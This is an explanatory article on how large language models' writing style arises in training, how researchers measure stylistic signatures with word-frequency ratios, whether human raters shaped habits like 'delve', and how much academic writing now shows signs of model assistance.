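# How the style of AI writing changes human language and readers' trust

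## What a language model's writing style is and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write in a style that many readers now recognise. A person reporting on a town library might write, "The library now opens on Sundays, and more families come." A chatbot given the same facts might write, "The library's new Sunday hours aren't just a scheduling change; they mark a meaningful step toward a more vibrant, connected community." The second sentence uses only ordinary English words, and people wrote sentences like it long before chatbots existed, but such sentences are now far more common.

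Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have studied three questions about this style. The first is whether it spreads into academic papers, web pages and the words people choose when no model is helping them. The second is how it affects readers' trust when they miss it, recognise it or wrongly suspect it. The third is whether it returns to the models through their training text and through the people and models that rate their answers. Studies of these questions are easy to misread because they measure different things. Finding text that a model wrote is different from finding that a person has picked up a word from chatbots, and readers may think a text is good but still rate its writer lower once they believe that AI was involved.

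### How developers make a model, and where a habit can get in

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, its developers run an enormous collection of text through it and adjust the numbers until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a recipe, it writes more of the recipe, but it does not reliably answer questions.

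The training that follows is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes as more next-word training on a smaller set of curated conversations, each pairing a user's request with a good answer. Developers then train the model on preference data. Raters, who may be people or other models, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give answers scores that predict those choices, and adjust the language model until its answers score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

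A stylistic habit could enter at any of these steps. The pretraining text already contains such habits, and a growing share of it comes from earlier models. The example answers can carry the habits of the people or models that wrote them, and raters may favour prose that looks careful and well organised. The procedure that picks each word from the model's predictions also affects style. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that always choosing among the most likely words produces fluent text with less variety than human writing.

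Most of the shift away from human style seems to happen after pretraining. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of human texts in five genres, from news to fiction, at roughly the human length. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. Part of that gap may come from the detector, since detectors are trained largely on chatbot output. But the base models' text was also closer to human writing on a measure that uses no detector. In every genre, it shared longer word-for-word stretches with a large collection of pre-2023 writing than the post-trained text did.

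Pretraining may still contribute to the style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), an old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did very well, and one suggested reason is that its training data contained no output from earlier models. But a later base model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, did best, so model-written text in the pretraining data is unlikely to be the main source.

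Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, looked for the stage of post-training at which models start giving the same one-word answers. Parikh asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. People's answers varied more than the models' in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human answers. In three training recipes with public intermediate versions, the largest single shift toward the common answers came with supervised fine-tuning, and later stages changed little. One-word answers are only a small part of style, though, and other habits may appear at other stages.

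OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the company's own account of why its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more from GPT-5.1 on. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A reward signal meant to encourage this personality scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. OpenAI also found many such mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's explanation is that the reward produced the habit, and that reusing the models' own answers as training examples then kept it going.

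### A signature is a difference in rates

Researchers define a language model's writing style by comparing it with human writing, since people use the same words. A stylistic signature is a set of words, constructions or punctuation habits that a model uses at a measurably different rate from human writers on the same task. The task must be the same because word choice also depends on genre. "Tapestry" is unremarkable in a novel but odd in a budget report, so comparing chatbot novels with human budget reports would mostly measure the difference between novels and reports.

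Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared models and people on the same writing task. They gathered 12,000 human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. Then they counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate. It used "tapestry" 155 times as often as people did, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs. A model's style also includes what it uses less than people do, and GPT-4o used the passive voice without a named agent about half as often as the human writers.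 The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to the human rates, which agrees with the detector results. All six models date from 2024, so the figures describe only that generation.

Single words are the best-known part of a signature, but constructions such as "not X but Y", which classical rhetoric calls epanorthosis, may annoy readers more. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." and reports early signs that models overuse the construction in some genres and underuse it in others. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found that the related phrase "rather than" is seven times as frequent in 2026 papers on language technology as in those from 2019. The signature also includes punctuation and layout.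 According to *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), post-trained models use more headers, lists and bold type than their base versions, and the same tendency toward visible structure may encourage em dashes. Tone is harder to count because hedging and enthusiasm can be worded in many ways, so researchers often ask another model to score it.

### The log prevalence ratio

For words, a simple number does most of the work. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, ranks them by the log prevalence ratio:

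LPR(word) = ln (share of model texts containing the word ÷ share of human texts containing the word)

Suppose, to take an invented case, that a word appears in 1.2% of model texts and 0.1% of human texts on the same task. The ratio is 12, and its natural logarithm is about 2.5. A word that both use equally often scores 0. One that the model uses a twelfth as often as people do scores about −2.5, so the logarithm puts overuse and underuse on the same scale. ("Prevalence" has a second meaning in this field: the share of texts in a collection that a model helped to write.)

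Juzek applied the measure to news sentences from 2020 and 2021, up to 100,000 per language. Juzek gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each sentence and compared its continuation with the human second half over a window of 12 tokens. Each word counts at most once per window, which guards against distortion from repetition. In Reinhart and colleagues' study, for example, one Llama base model seemed to use "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single document repeated the name 308 times.

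The verb "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human windows and 5,180 of the model's, which gives it a score of 5.75. "Additionally" appeared in 421 model windows and no human ones. Juzek adds half an occurrence to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so the word scores 6.74. A single human use would have lowered the score to about 5.6. The order of words at the top of the list therefore depends partly on chance, and Juzek ignores any word with fewer than 20 model occurrences.

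A high ratio can also come from a small increase in the number of texts that use a word. If another invented word appears in 20% of human texts and 30% of model texts, it scores only 0.4, but it appears in ten more model texts per hundred, compared with about one more for the word with a ratio of 12. Juzek therefore reports the plain difference alongside the ratio.

The ratio can't reliably show whether a model wrote a particular text. In a set of 10,000 texts, of which models wrote 1,000, the invented word with a ratio of 12 would appear in 12 model texts and 9 human ones. A reader who treated the word as proof of machine authorship would be wrong about 9 of those 21 texts and would miss the other 988 model texts.

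### Signatures belong to particular models and dates

An idiolect is one person's way of using a language. Karolina Rudnicka, a linguist at the University of Gdańsk, has argued in Scientific American that chatbots have idiolects too, which may change from version to version. According to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Rudnicka compared texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini and found that they were as distinct as the work of two human authors, and that ChatGPT's were more formal.

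*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) tested the idea on a much larger scale. Druck's team at the marketing agency Graphite compared 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine recent models wrote on the same topics. According to Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026), every model received one fixed prompt that didn't tell it to imitate a person or suppress known habits. The team counted as a "tell" any word, short phrase or pattern with a gap in it that a model used at least twice as often as the human writers and that was frequent enough to measure. They found nearly 13,000 tells besides the em dash.

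Of these, 65% occurred in only one model family (successive versions from one company). An October update to Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) added Claude Opus 5.5. The table compares it with the newest model from each family in the original study. The multiples are relative to the human articles.

| Model | Typical overused phrasing | Em dashes | Score for "mannered prose" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
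| GPT-6 Astra | "rather than", "not simply" and other corrections (12 times as a group) | 88% below the human rate | 1.2 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | "single most"; "less like a … and more like" (105 times) | about the human rate | about 2.5 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | "furthermore"; intensifiers such as "absolutely" (13 times as a group) | far below the human rate | about 2.5 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | "this matters" (116 times); "is more than a … it" (98 times) | almost none | 1.6 times |

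"Mannered prose" uses metaphor and flourish instead of direct statement. Claude Opus 5, one of the models under study, assigned the scores, but the phrase counts did not require a judge.

Model families often share a rhetorical move but word it differently. GPT and Claude both define things by contrast, but Astra tends to use "not simply" while Opus 5 tends to use "less like a … and more like". The best-known signs of AI writing, such as "delve" and "landscape", are fading in every model family, with the average strength of 11 of them down by 21% to 50%. Astra now uses them less often than the human writers did.

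New habits replace the old ones. Only 45% of the tells that Druck's team found in Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were common to both. Claude Opus 5.5 has almost as many tells as Opus 5 (2,548 against 2,666), but the list changed. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, and Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did. Em dashes fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015 in Opus 5.5. The human writers in this sample used em dashes far more than either of the newest models, so a reader who takes them as a sign of AI authorship would be wrong about both. Newer models are also not consistently closer to human writing. Graphite measured how far each model's overall word use is from that of the human articles, and the distance shrank by 19% between the last two versions of Claude but grew by 8% between the last two of GPT.

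All these numbers come from web articles written from a bare prompt. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested other genres. It had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news and opinion pieces, then asked leading models to name the company behind each text without a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it never identified the exact model behind a text from the 24 models released in 2026. Its stated reasons, and those of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, included very small habits, such as GPT leaving out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude putting spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixing curly and straight quotation marks.

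Opus 5.5 correctly attributed only 20% of the texts from the other eight companies, and some of the errors were consistent. The three best-performing models in the test each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, had correctly attributed 93% of the texts by an earlier release, Kimi K2.5, to Moonshot. A separate statistical analysis of the texts showed the same shift toward Claude, which suggests that the models were not just falling back on a company they knew when they met an unfamiliar style. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If that is what happened, Kimi K3 picked up Claude's style along with whatever else its developers wanted.

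## Whether human raters taught models the style

Post-training moves a model away from human style more than pretraining does, but human raters take part in only some of it. Some evidence supports the popular explanation that models use words such as "delve" because the people who compared answers liked those words, but it is weaker than the explanation's popularity suggests.

### What would tell the causes apart

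*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) lists several possible causes of word overuse, and each should leave different traces. If the training text is the cause, the words should be about as common there as in the model's output, and the base model should already use them heavily. If the model's design is the cause, such as the network's architecture or the algorithm that cuts text into tokens, a base model and its post-trained version should behave alike, because they share that design. If fine-tuning examples are the cause, the overuse should appear before raters' choices enter the training. If raters are the cause, the overuse should grow during preference training, and people who choose between two versions of a text should pick the one with the overused words.

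The causes can also combine. Researchers could separate them cleanly by training one model many times and changing one factor each time, but that is too expensive for most of them. Developers also keep much of their data and procedure secret, so outsiders have had to rely on indirect evidence.

### Twenty-one words in medical abstracts

Juzek and Ward counted words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. About 7,300 words were significantly more frequent in early 2024 than in 2020. Starting with the words whose frequency had risen most steeply, the two authors independently removed those with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron", until they had 50 left.

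A word can become more common for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so they added a second filter. They had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in GPT-3.5's abstracts than in the human originals. These include four forms of "delve", as well as "intricate", "underscore", "realm" and "garnered". "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words in PubMed.

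They then looked for the cause. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in GPT-3.5's abstracts, but at most 3.2 times per million in PubMed, a preprint archive, a news collection and Wikipedia. This is evidence against the training text as the cause, although nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the model trained on. Parikh's one-word answers also suggest that models do not simply repeat common words, because the most frequent answer, "serendipity", ranked 113th in general frequency among the 122 words that the models gave.

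To test the role of architecture, Juzek and Ward used Meta's Llama 2, which comes as a base model and a chat model with the same architecture. They ran human abstracts and GPT-3.5's abstracts through both and computed per-word entropy, which is lower when a text better fits the model's predictions. The base model gave nearly the same value for the human abstracts (1.62) and GPT-3.5's (1.63). The chat model gave 1.05 and 0.89, so post-training had improved the fit to both sets, but more for GPT-3.5's. Architecture can't explain this difference because the two models share it. But Llama 2 Chat had been through both fine-tuning and rater feedback, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The entropy was also computed over whole abstracts, so the 21 words may have had little to do with the result.

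To test the remaining explanation, the human raters, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies. Each person saw 20 pairs of short abstracts and said which abstract in each pair they preferred. In half of the pairs, GPT-3.5 had written both abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. The other pairs were distractors, in which neither abstract had the words.

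Overall, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). In half of the 30 test pairs, the abstract with the words used "delve" in its first sentence, and participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they preferred the abstract with the words by less than two points, which is also within chance.

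Juzek and Ward call the experiment inconclusive. They had to discard far more data than they expected, and they had not originally planned to analyse the "delve" pairs separately. Splitting the 607 usable ratings left about 300 in each group. With so few ratings, chance alone moves a percentage by about three points, and the preference they were looking for was probably smaller. Adding a word can also make an abstract worse. For example, "surpasses" reads badly in a summary of a paper that doesn't report one thing outperforming another. By 2024 "delve" was also notorious, so participants may have recognised it as a chatbot's word and avoided it. The people who rated GPT-3.5's answers before its release had no such reason to.

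Later papers have sometimes overstated Juzek and Ward's result. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) says their study concluded that preference training is the most likely origin of the words, but Juzek and Ward wrote only that their Llama comparison was consistent with that. *Artificial Epanorthosis* calls rater feedback "probably the decisive" source of the "not X but Y" habit, but acknowledges that this extrapolates from Juzek and Ward's work on single words.

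### The larger rating experiment

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a new word list and a more direct comparison between a base model and its post-trained version. Llama 3.2 Base and Llama 3.2 Instruct each continued 9,853 PubMed abstracts from the halfway point. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 uses per million in the base model's text to 51.4 in the Instruct model's, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The method makes some mistakes, such as flagging "radar," which rose 27-fold because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model stayed on the subject. Still, of 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the human-written second halves.

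Each word then received a score, its percentage increase from base to Instruct divided by 1,000:

score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (rate in Instruct − rate in Base) ÷ rate in Base

An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores. Juzek and Ward had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and threw out any that contained one of the 21 notorious words. For each paper, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one of about the same length, then kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps. The high versions averaged 7.2 and the low ones 1.7. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 to the score, so one word could decide which version counted as high.

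Developers often hire raters in poorer countries, so the 400 participants, 90% of them in Africa, came from poorer countries where English is an official or widely used language. After exclusions for inattention and speed, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), using a test that treats every rating as independent, even though each participant gave up to 20 ratings and each pair received more than 100. They also ran an analysis that allows for this dependence, but they tested its estimate against zero, when the relevant comparison is an even split. Its reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 2.4-point lead over an even split is only one and a half standard errors. The evidence is suggestive, but weaker than the first test implies. Some of the preference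 may also have come from other features of the high-scoring abstracts, such as their sentence structure. "Nuanced" seems to have had the same effect as "delve". Participants chose the high-scoring version in 46.6% of the ratings where it contained the word and in 54.5% of the others.

A preference this small could still matter after training. In the usual model of pairwise choice, a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

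P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score that the reward model learns. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476), or about 0.1. In the ideal solution of the training problem, the odds of the better-scoring answer rise by a factor of e^(gap ÷ β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 2.6, and with β at 0.02 it is about 120. Real training only approximates this solution, but a bias that nobody would notice in one comparison can become obvious in the output.

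### Fine-tuning examples are also a suspect

Like the Llama 2 test, the base-to-Instruct comparison can't separate the effect of human raters from that of example answers, because the Instruct model learned from both. Juzek and Ward judged that no other difference between the two models was known to cause word overuse. Later work on models with public intermediate versions makes that doubtful. Parikh found that supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn from example answers, did the most to push models toward the same one-word answers, and "serendipity" appeared at that stage.

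Peng, Jing and colleagues (*Not X, but When*, 2026) measured how often five families of open models used the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". In all five, it was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model, and it rose again in the two families with a preference-trained version. In those two families' public preference data, the preferred answers also contained it more often than the rejected ones, by 14.7% and 26.5%. Models as well as people choose the preferred answers in such data, so this is not evidence about human raters alone.

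Both stages therefore seem to contribute, but most of the open versions don't show the overuse people complain about. Ten of the twelve used the construction at little more than half the human rate or less, while five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers did. Peng and colleagues also note that their comparison is observational, and that only controlled retraining could identify the cause.

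Models also overuse similar words in different languages, which is another clue. Juzek's comparison of 34 languages found a verb like "emphasize" among the overused words in 24 of them. According to the Korean study, tuning on mostly English data would produce this overlap, because the favourites in other languages would be translations of the English ones. But pretraining text is also largely English, so the overlap doesn't show that tuning is the cause. The best-documented case, OpenAI's goblins, did begin with a reward, but that reward was designed to encourage a personality, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve human raters.

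### Whose words a model should use

If raters shaped the vocabulary, a model that overuses "underscore" has learned what its training rewarded. Juzek and Ward therefore ask whose preferences a model should match. Raters tend to be young and to work in the Global South, while most complaints about "delve" have come from the Global North. Almost all of the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT, so models may be speeding up an ordinary generational change in language.

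Juzek and Ward also suggest that hurried raters who skim an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, in which case the model learns a shortcut rather than a real preference. They leave open whether developers should intervene, but suggest that those who do could hire a wider range of raters or rebalance the preference data afterwards. They note that changes in English have mostly spread from richer countries to poorer ones, and that workers in insecure jobs in the Global South may now be changing the English of everyone who uses a chatbot.

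### Whether "delve" came from African English

A more specific claim, already popular before these experiments, is that "delve" reached ChatGPT through African annotators. Alex Hern suggested this in The Guardian in April 2024, and Simon Willison's blog post *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* summarises the reasoning. Nigerians had objected when the investor Paul Graham treated the word as a sign of bad writing, because formal Nigerian English has a slightly different vocabulary. Companies such as OpenAI often send annotation work to countries like Nigeria, where people have excellent English and wages are low. Annotators then vote on the best answers. Each step is plausible, but none shows that raters chose answers because they contained "delve".

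The best-known African work for OpenAI was labelling harmful content, which doesn't involve choosing the better of two well-written answers. Eco-Business' *AI boom is dream and nightmare for workers in Global South*, citing a Time investigation, reports that workers in Kenya labelled content that included hate speech and images of violence and sexual abuse. Eco-Business also quotes a rater in Nigeria, so the workforce Hern described exists.

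Word counts give little evidence either way. Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which samples many national varieties, and found none in which the 21 words were especially common. But most of its samples contain only about a million words, which is very few for measuring a rare verb. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in written Nigerian English as in American English, but the Nigerian figure is based on five occurrences.

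Chooi also tested the idea on two Meta models, Llama 2, released in July 2023, and Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. In March 2024 Remotasks, the annotation platform of the data company Scale AI, shut out its Nigerian workers. If Meta used Scale AI, which Chooi thinks highly likely, Nigerians may have rated answers for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1.

Chooi gave the same prompts to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and compared the two-word sequences in their answers with those in Nigerian and American English. The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Subtracting a model's distance to Nigerian English from its distance to American English gives a number that is higher when the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English. This number was 0.0149 for both base models. Post-training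 raised it to 0.0182 in Llama 2 and lowered it to 0.0133 in Llama 3.1.

The direction fits the hypothesis, but the shift is tiny, and Llama 2 moved closer to Nigerian English only in relative terms. Post-training moved the model slightly away from Nigerian English (from 0.6913 to 0.6946) and further away from American English. The two samples of English also differ in subject matter as well as nationality, and Meta changed other parts of its post-training between the two releases. Chooi's best qualitative evidence is that the post-trained Llama 2 avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English does, while Llama 3.1 moved toward them.

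The counts for "delve" itself don't support the hypothesis, and the claim that African raters gave ChatGPT the word remains unproven. The post-trained Llama 2 used it 7 times in about 224,000 word pairs, and the post-trained Llama 3.1, which on this account had no Nigerian raters, used it 12 times in about 244,000. Chooi draws no conclusion from so few cases. Juzek and Ward's larger experiment can't settle the question either, because although most of its participants were African, it excluded texts with "delve" and had no comparison group from elsewhere.

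### Length, lists and bold type

There is much stronger evidence that raters reward length than that they reward any single word. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people scored answers from 21 models out of 100. Before the conversations, participants said how much they valued qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness, but they were not asked about length or layout.

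Among answers to the same prompt, and after adjusting for which model wrote them, an answer one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.56 points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in lists, headings and bold lines added 1.93 points. Relevance to the prompt, measured by a program, added 3.69. Participants also saw longer answers as more factual and informative, which suggests they used length as a sign of quality.

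Participants may have had good reason to prefer longer answers. The median answer was only 57 words long, so a longer one may have contained more. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, against 7% who asked for a shorter one, and people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores. The effect of length fell to 1.84 points when participants compared two answers from the same model later in a conversation. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers were on average only about three words longer than rejected ones.

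What a model can learn about layout from human raters depends heavily on which comparisons the developer collects. A reward model can learn to favor bold type only from pairs of answers that differ in it. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that the two answers differed in their use of bold and italics in 60% of the pairs from a public chatbot "arena", where visitors vote between answers, but in only 2% of the pairs from PRISM. Training on arena votes therefore gives a reward model far more chances to learn this preference.

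### Whether a rating is a preference at all

All of this assumes that ratings record what raters want, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on, often forming one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The exchange was exactly the same in 44 of the 136, and the researchers judged that in 25 of those the person had no real view to report. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Because the 44 cases were selected for their inconsistent scores, they illustrate unstable ratings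 but don't show how common they are.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing them flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has shown an equally large effect for writing style. The result also doesn't establish which verdicts were right, since the consistent annotators may just have been stricter.

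Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over many raters doesn't remove the inconsistency they found, because the errors lean in one direction. The inconsistency also persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which is evidence against inattention as the cause. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

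Choices between two competent answers are less clear-cut. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but if judgements change about a third of the time, an extra paragraph, a tidy list or a formal-sounding word could tip them. Random changes of mind cancel out over thousands of ratings, but the reward model learns a slight preference that most raters share.

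## How much academic and web writing carries the style

The words that AI models favour have become far more common in published writing since ChatGPT's release. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026) reports that across six large databases of scholarly papers, "delve" rose by 1,500% between 2022 and 2024, "underscore" by 1,000% and "intricate" by 700%. These figures don't measure the share of papers that a model helped to write, because a rare word can multiply many times and still appear in very few papers. Estimating that share takes a further step, and published estimates disagree mostly because researchers take that step differently.

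### Excess vocabulary

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method that epidemiologists used to estimate the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists counted deaths and subtracted the number expected from earlier years' data. Kobak and colleagues counted how often words appeared and subtracted the frequency expected from earlier years.

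For each word and year, they counted the abstracts that contained the word at least once and divided by the number of abstracts that year. They then worked out the share to expect in 2024 if earlier trends had continued, using only 2021 and 2022, because models could already have affected papers from 2023:

q = share in 2022 + 2 × (increase from 2021 to 2022)

If the share fell between 2021 and 2022, they counted the increase as zero, so q is never lower than the 2022 share. This keeps the estimate of excess cautious. Finally, they compared q with p, the share they observed in 2024, in two ways:

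gap = p − q

ratio = p ÷ q

Suppose a word appeared in 1.4% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.6% in 2022. The expected share for 2024 is 1.6 + 2 × 0.2, or 2%. If the word actually appeared in 12% of abstracts, the gap is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 6. The ratio highlights rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as frequent as expected, while the gap highlights common words such as "potential", whose share of abstracts was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

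The gap is also a lower bound on prevalence. Of every 1,000 abstracts in the invented case, 120 contain the word, and about 20 would have contained it without chatbots. Something put the word into the other 100. If that something was a model, then models worked on at least 100 of the 1,000 abstracts, or 10%, since each abstract counts only once. The true share is probably higher, because a model doesn't use the same word in everything it writes. If β is the prevalence and m is the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain the word, then

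p = (1 − β) × q + β × m

and so

β = (p − q) ÷ (m − q)

The prevalence of AI-assisted abstracts would be 10.2% if all of them contained the word (m = 100%) and 36% if only 30% did. Kobak and colleagues did not know m, so they reported only the lower bound.

The argument rests on the assumption that authors would have kept to the earlier trend without a model's help. If authors have picked up the word from chatbots and now use it unaided in 6% of abstracts, models account for a gap of 6 points, not 10. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this uptake from AI-assisted text. There is some evidence of such uptake in speech, but they expect it to be much smaller and slower.

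### At least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts

Kobak and colleagues analysed 15.1 million English-language abstracts in PubMed from 2010 to 2024. By their thresholds, 454 words were unusually frequent in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. The 2021 words were almost all about subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while the 2024 words were almost all style words, two-thirds of which were verbs.

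Any single word gives a weak bound (5.2% for "potential"), so the study counted abstracts containing at least one word from a group. The gap was 13.6 points for a group of 291 rarer style words and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within". The average, 13.5%, is the published lower bound for 2024, and it amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year. People still quote 10% from an earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), which covered abstracts only up to June 2024.

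The bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for those from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together and 41% for computational papers from China. Kobak and colleagues suspect that prevalence everywhere may be closer to the highest of these figures. Native English speakers may use models just as much but be better at noticing and deleting the odd words, which would partly explain the low figures.

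### Estimates that start from model-written samples

The other main approach is to measure m. Researchers have models write or revise text of the kind they are studying, then record how often each word appears in it and in human text from before ChatGPT. They then find the mix of the two that best matches the real collection. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,121,912 preprints and published papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The same group had earlier tried it on peer reviews for AI conferences. The news summary *New Study* (2025) gives their highest estimate as 22%, for computer science.

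A mixture estimate gives a figure for prevalence, not just a lower bound, but the figure depends on the model-written samples. In the invented case, an m of 30% implied a prevalence of 36%. With a different prompt, the model might have put the word into 60% of its abstracts, and the same papers would have given an estimate of 17%. Something similar happened with real data. For computer science abstracts from early 2024, Liang's group estimated 18%, and Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta estimated 35%. Nobody knows which prompts scientists use, so it isn't clear that either estimate is right.

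Fields seem to differ, whatever the exact shares. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, compared 823,798 preprint abstracts in computer science, physics and mathematics from before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that style changed most in computer science and very little in mathematics.

### Nine in ten biomedical papers

The highest estimate so far comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026). In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, they studied the full text of 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 and concluded that 89% of the papers from December 2025 showed signs of LLM assistance.

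They did not measure m. They used the fact that it can't exceed 100%, which turns the equation for β into

β ≥ (p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The gap of 17 points is a lower bound on the share of AI-assisted abstracts, and dividing it by 0.67, the share expected not to contain the word, raises the bound to 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then replaced the single word with a large group of words from the earlier study's list. A longer list makes an AI-assisted text more likely to contain at least one of the words, which brings the lower bound closer to the true prevalence. But a longer list also catches more unassisted papers, and the result becomes unstable when it catches almost all of them. They tried lists of different lengths, discarded the unstable ones and took the highest remaining result as their estimate.

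Their figures are so much higher than the earlier ones for two reasons. The calculation gives a higher estimate even for abstracts, 31% in 2024, which is more than twice the published bound of 13.5%. It gives 52% for full papers from that year, since a long text offers more places for a model to have helped. The 89% therefore means that a model probably worked on some part of nine papers in ten, and a paper with one polished paragraph counts the same as a paper drafted entirely by a model. For random 255-word passages, the December estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

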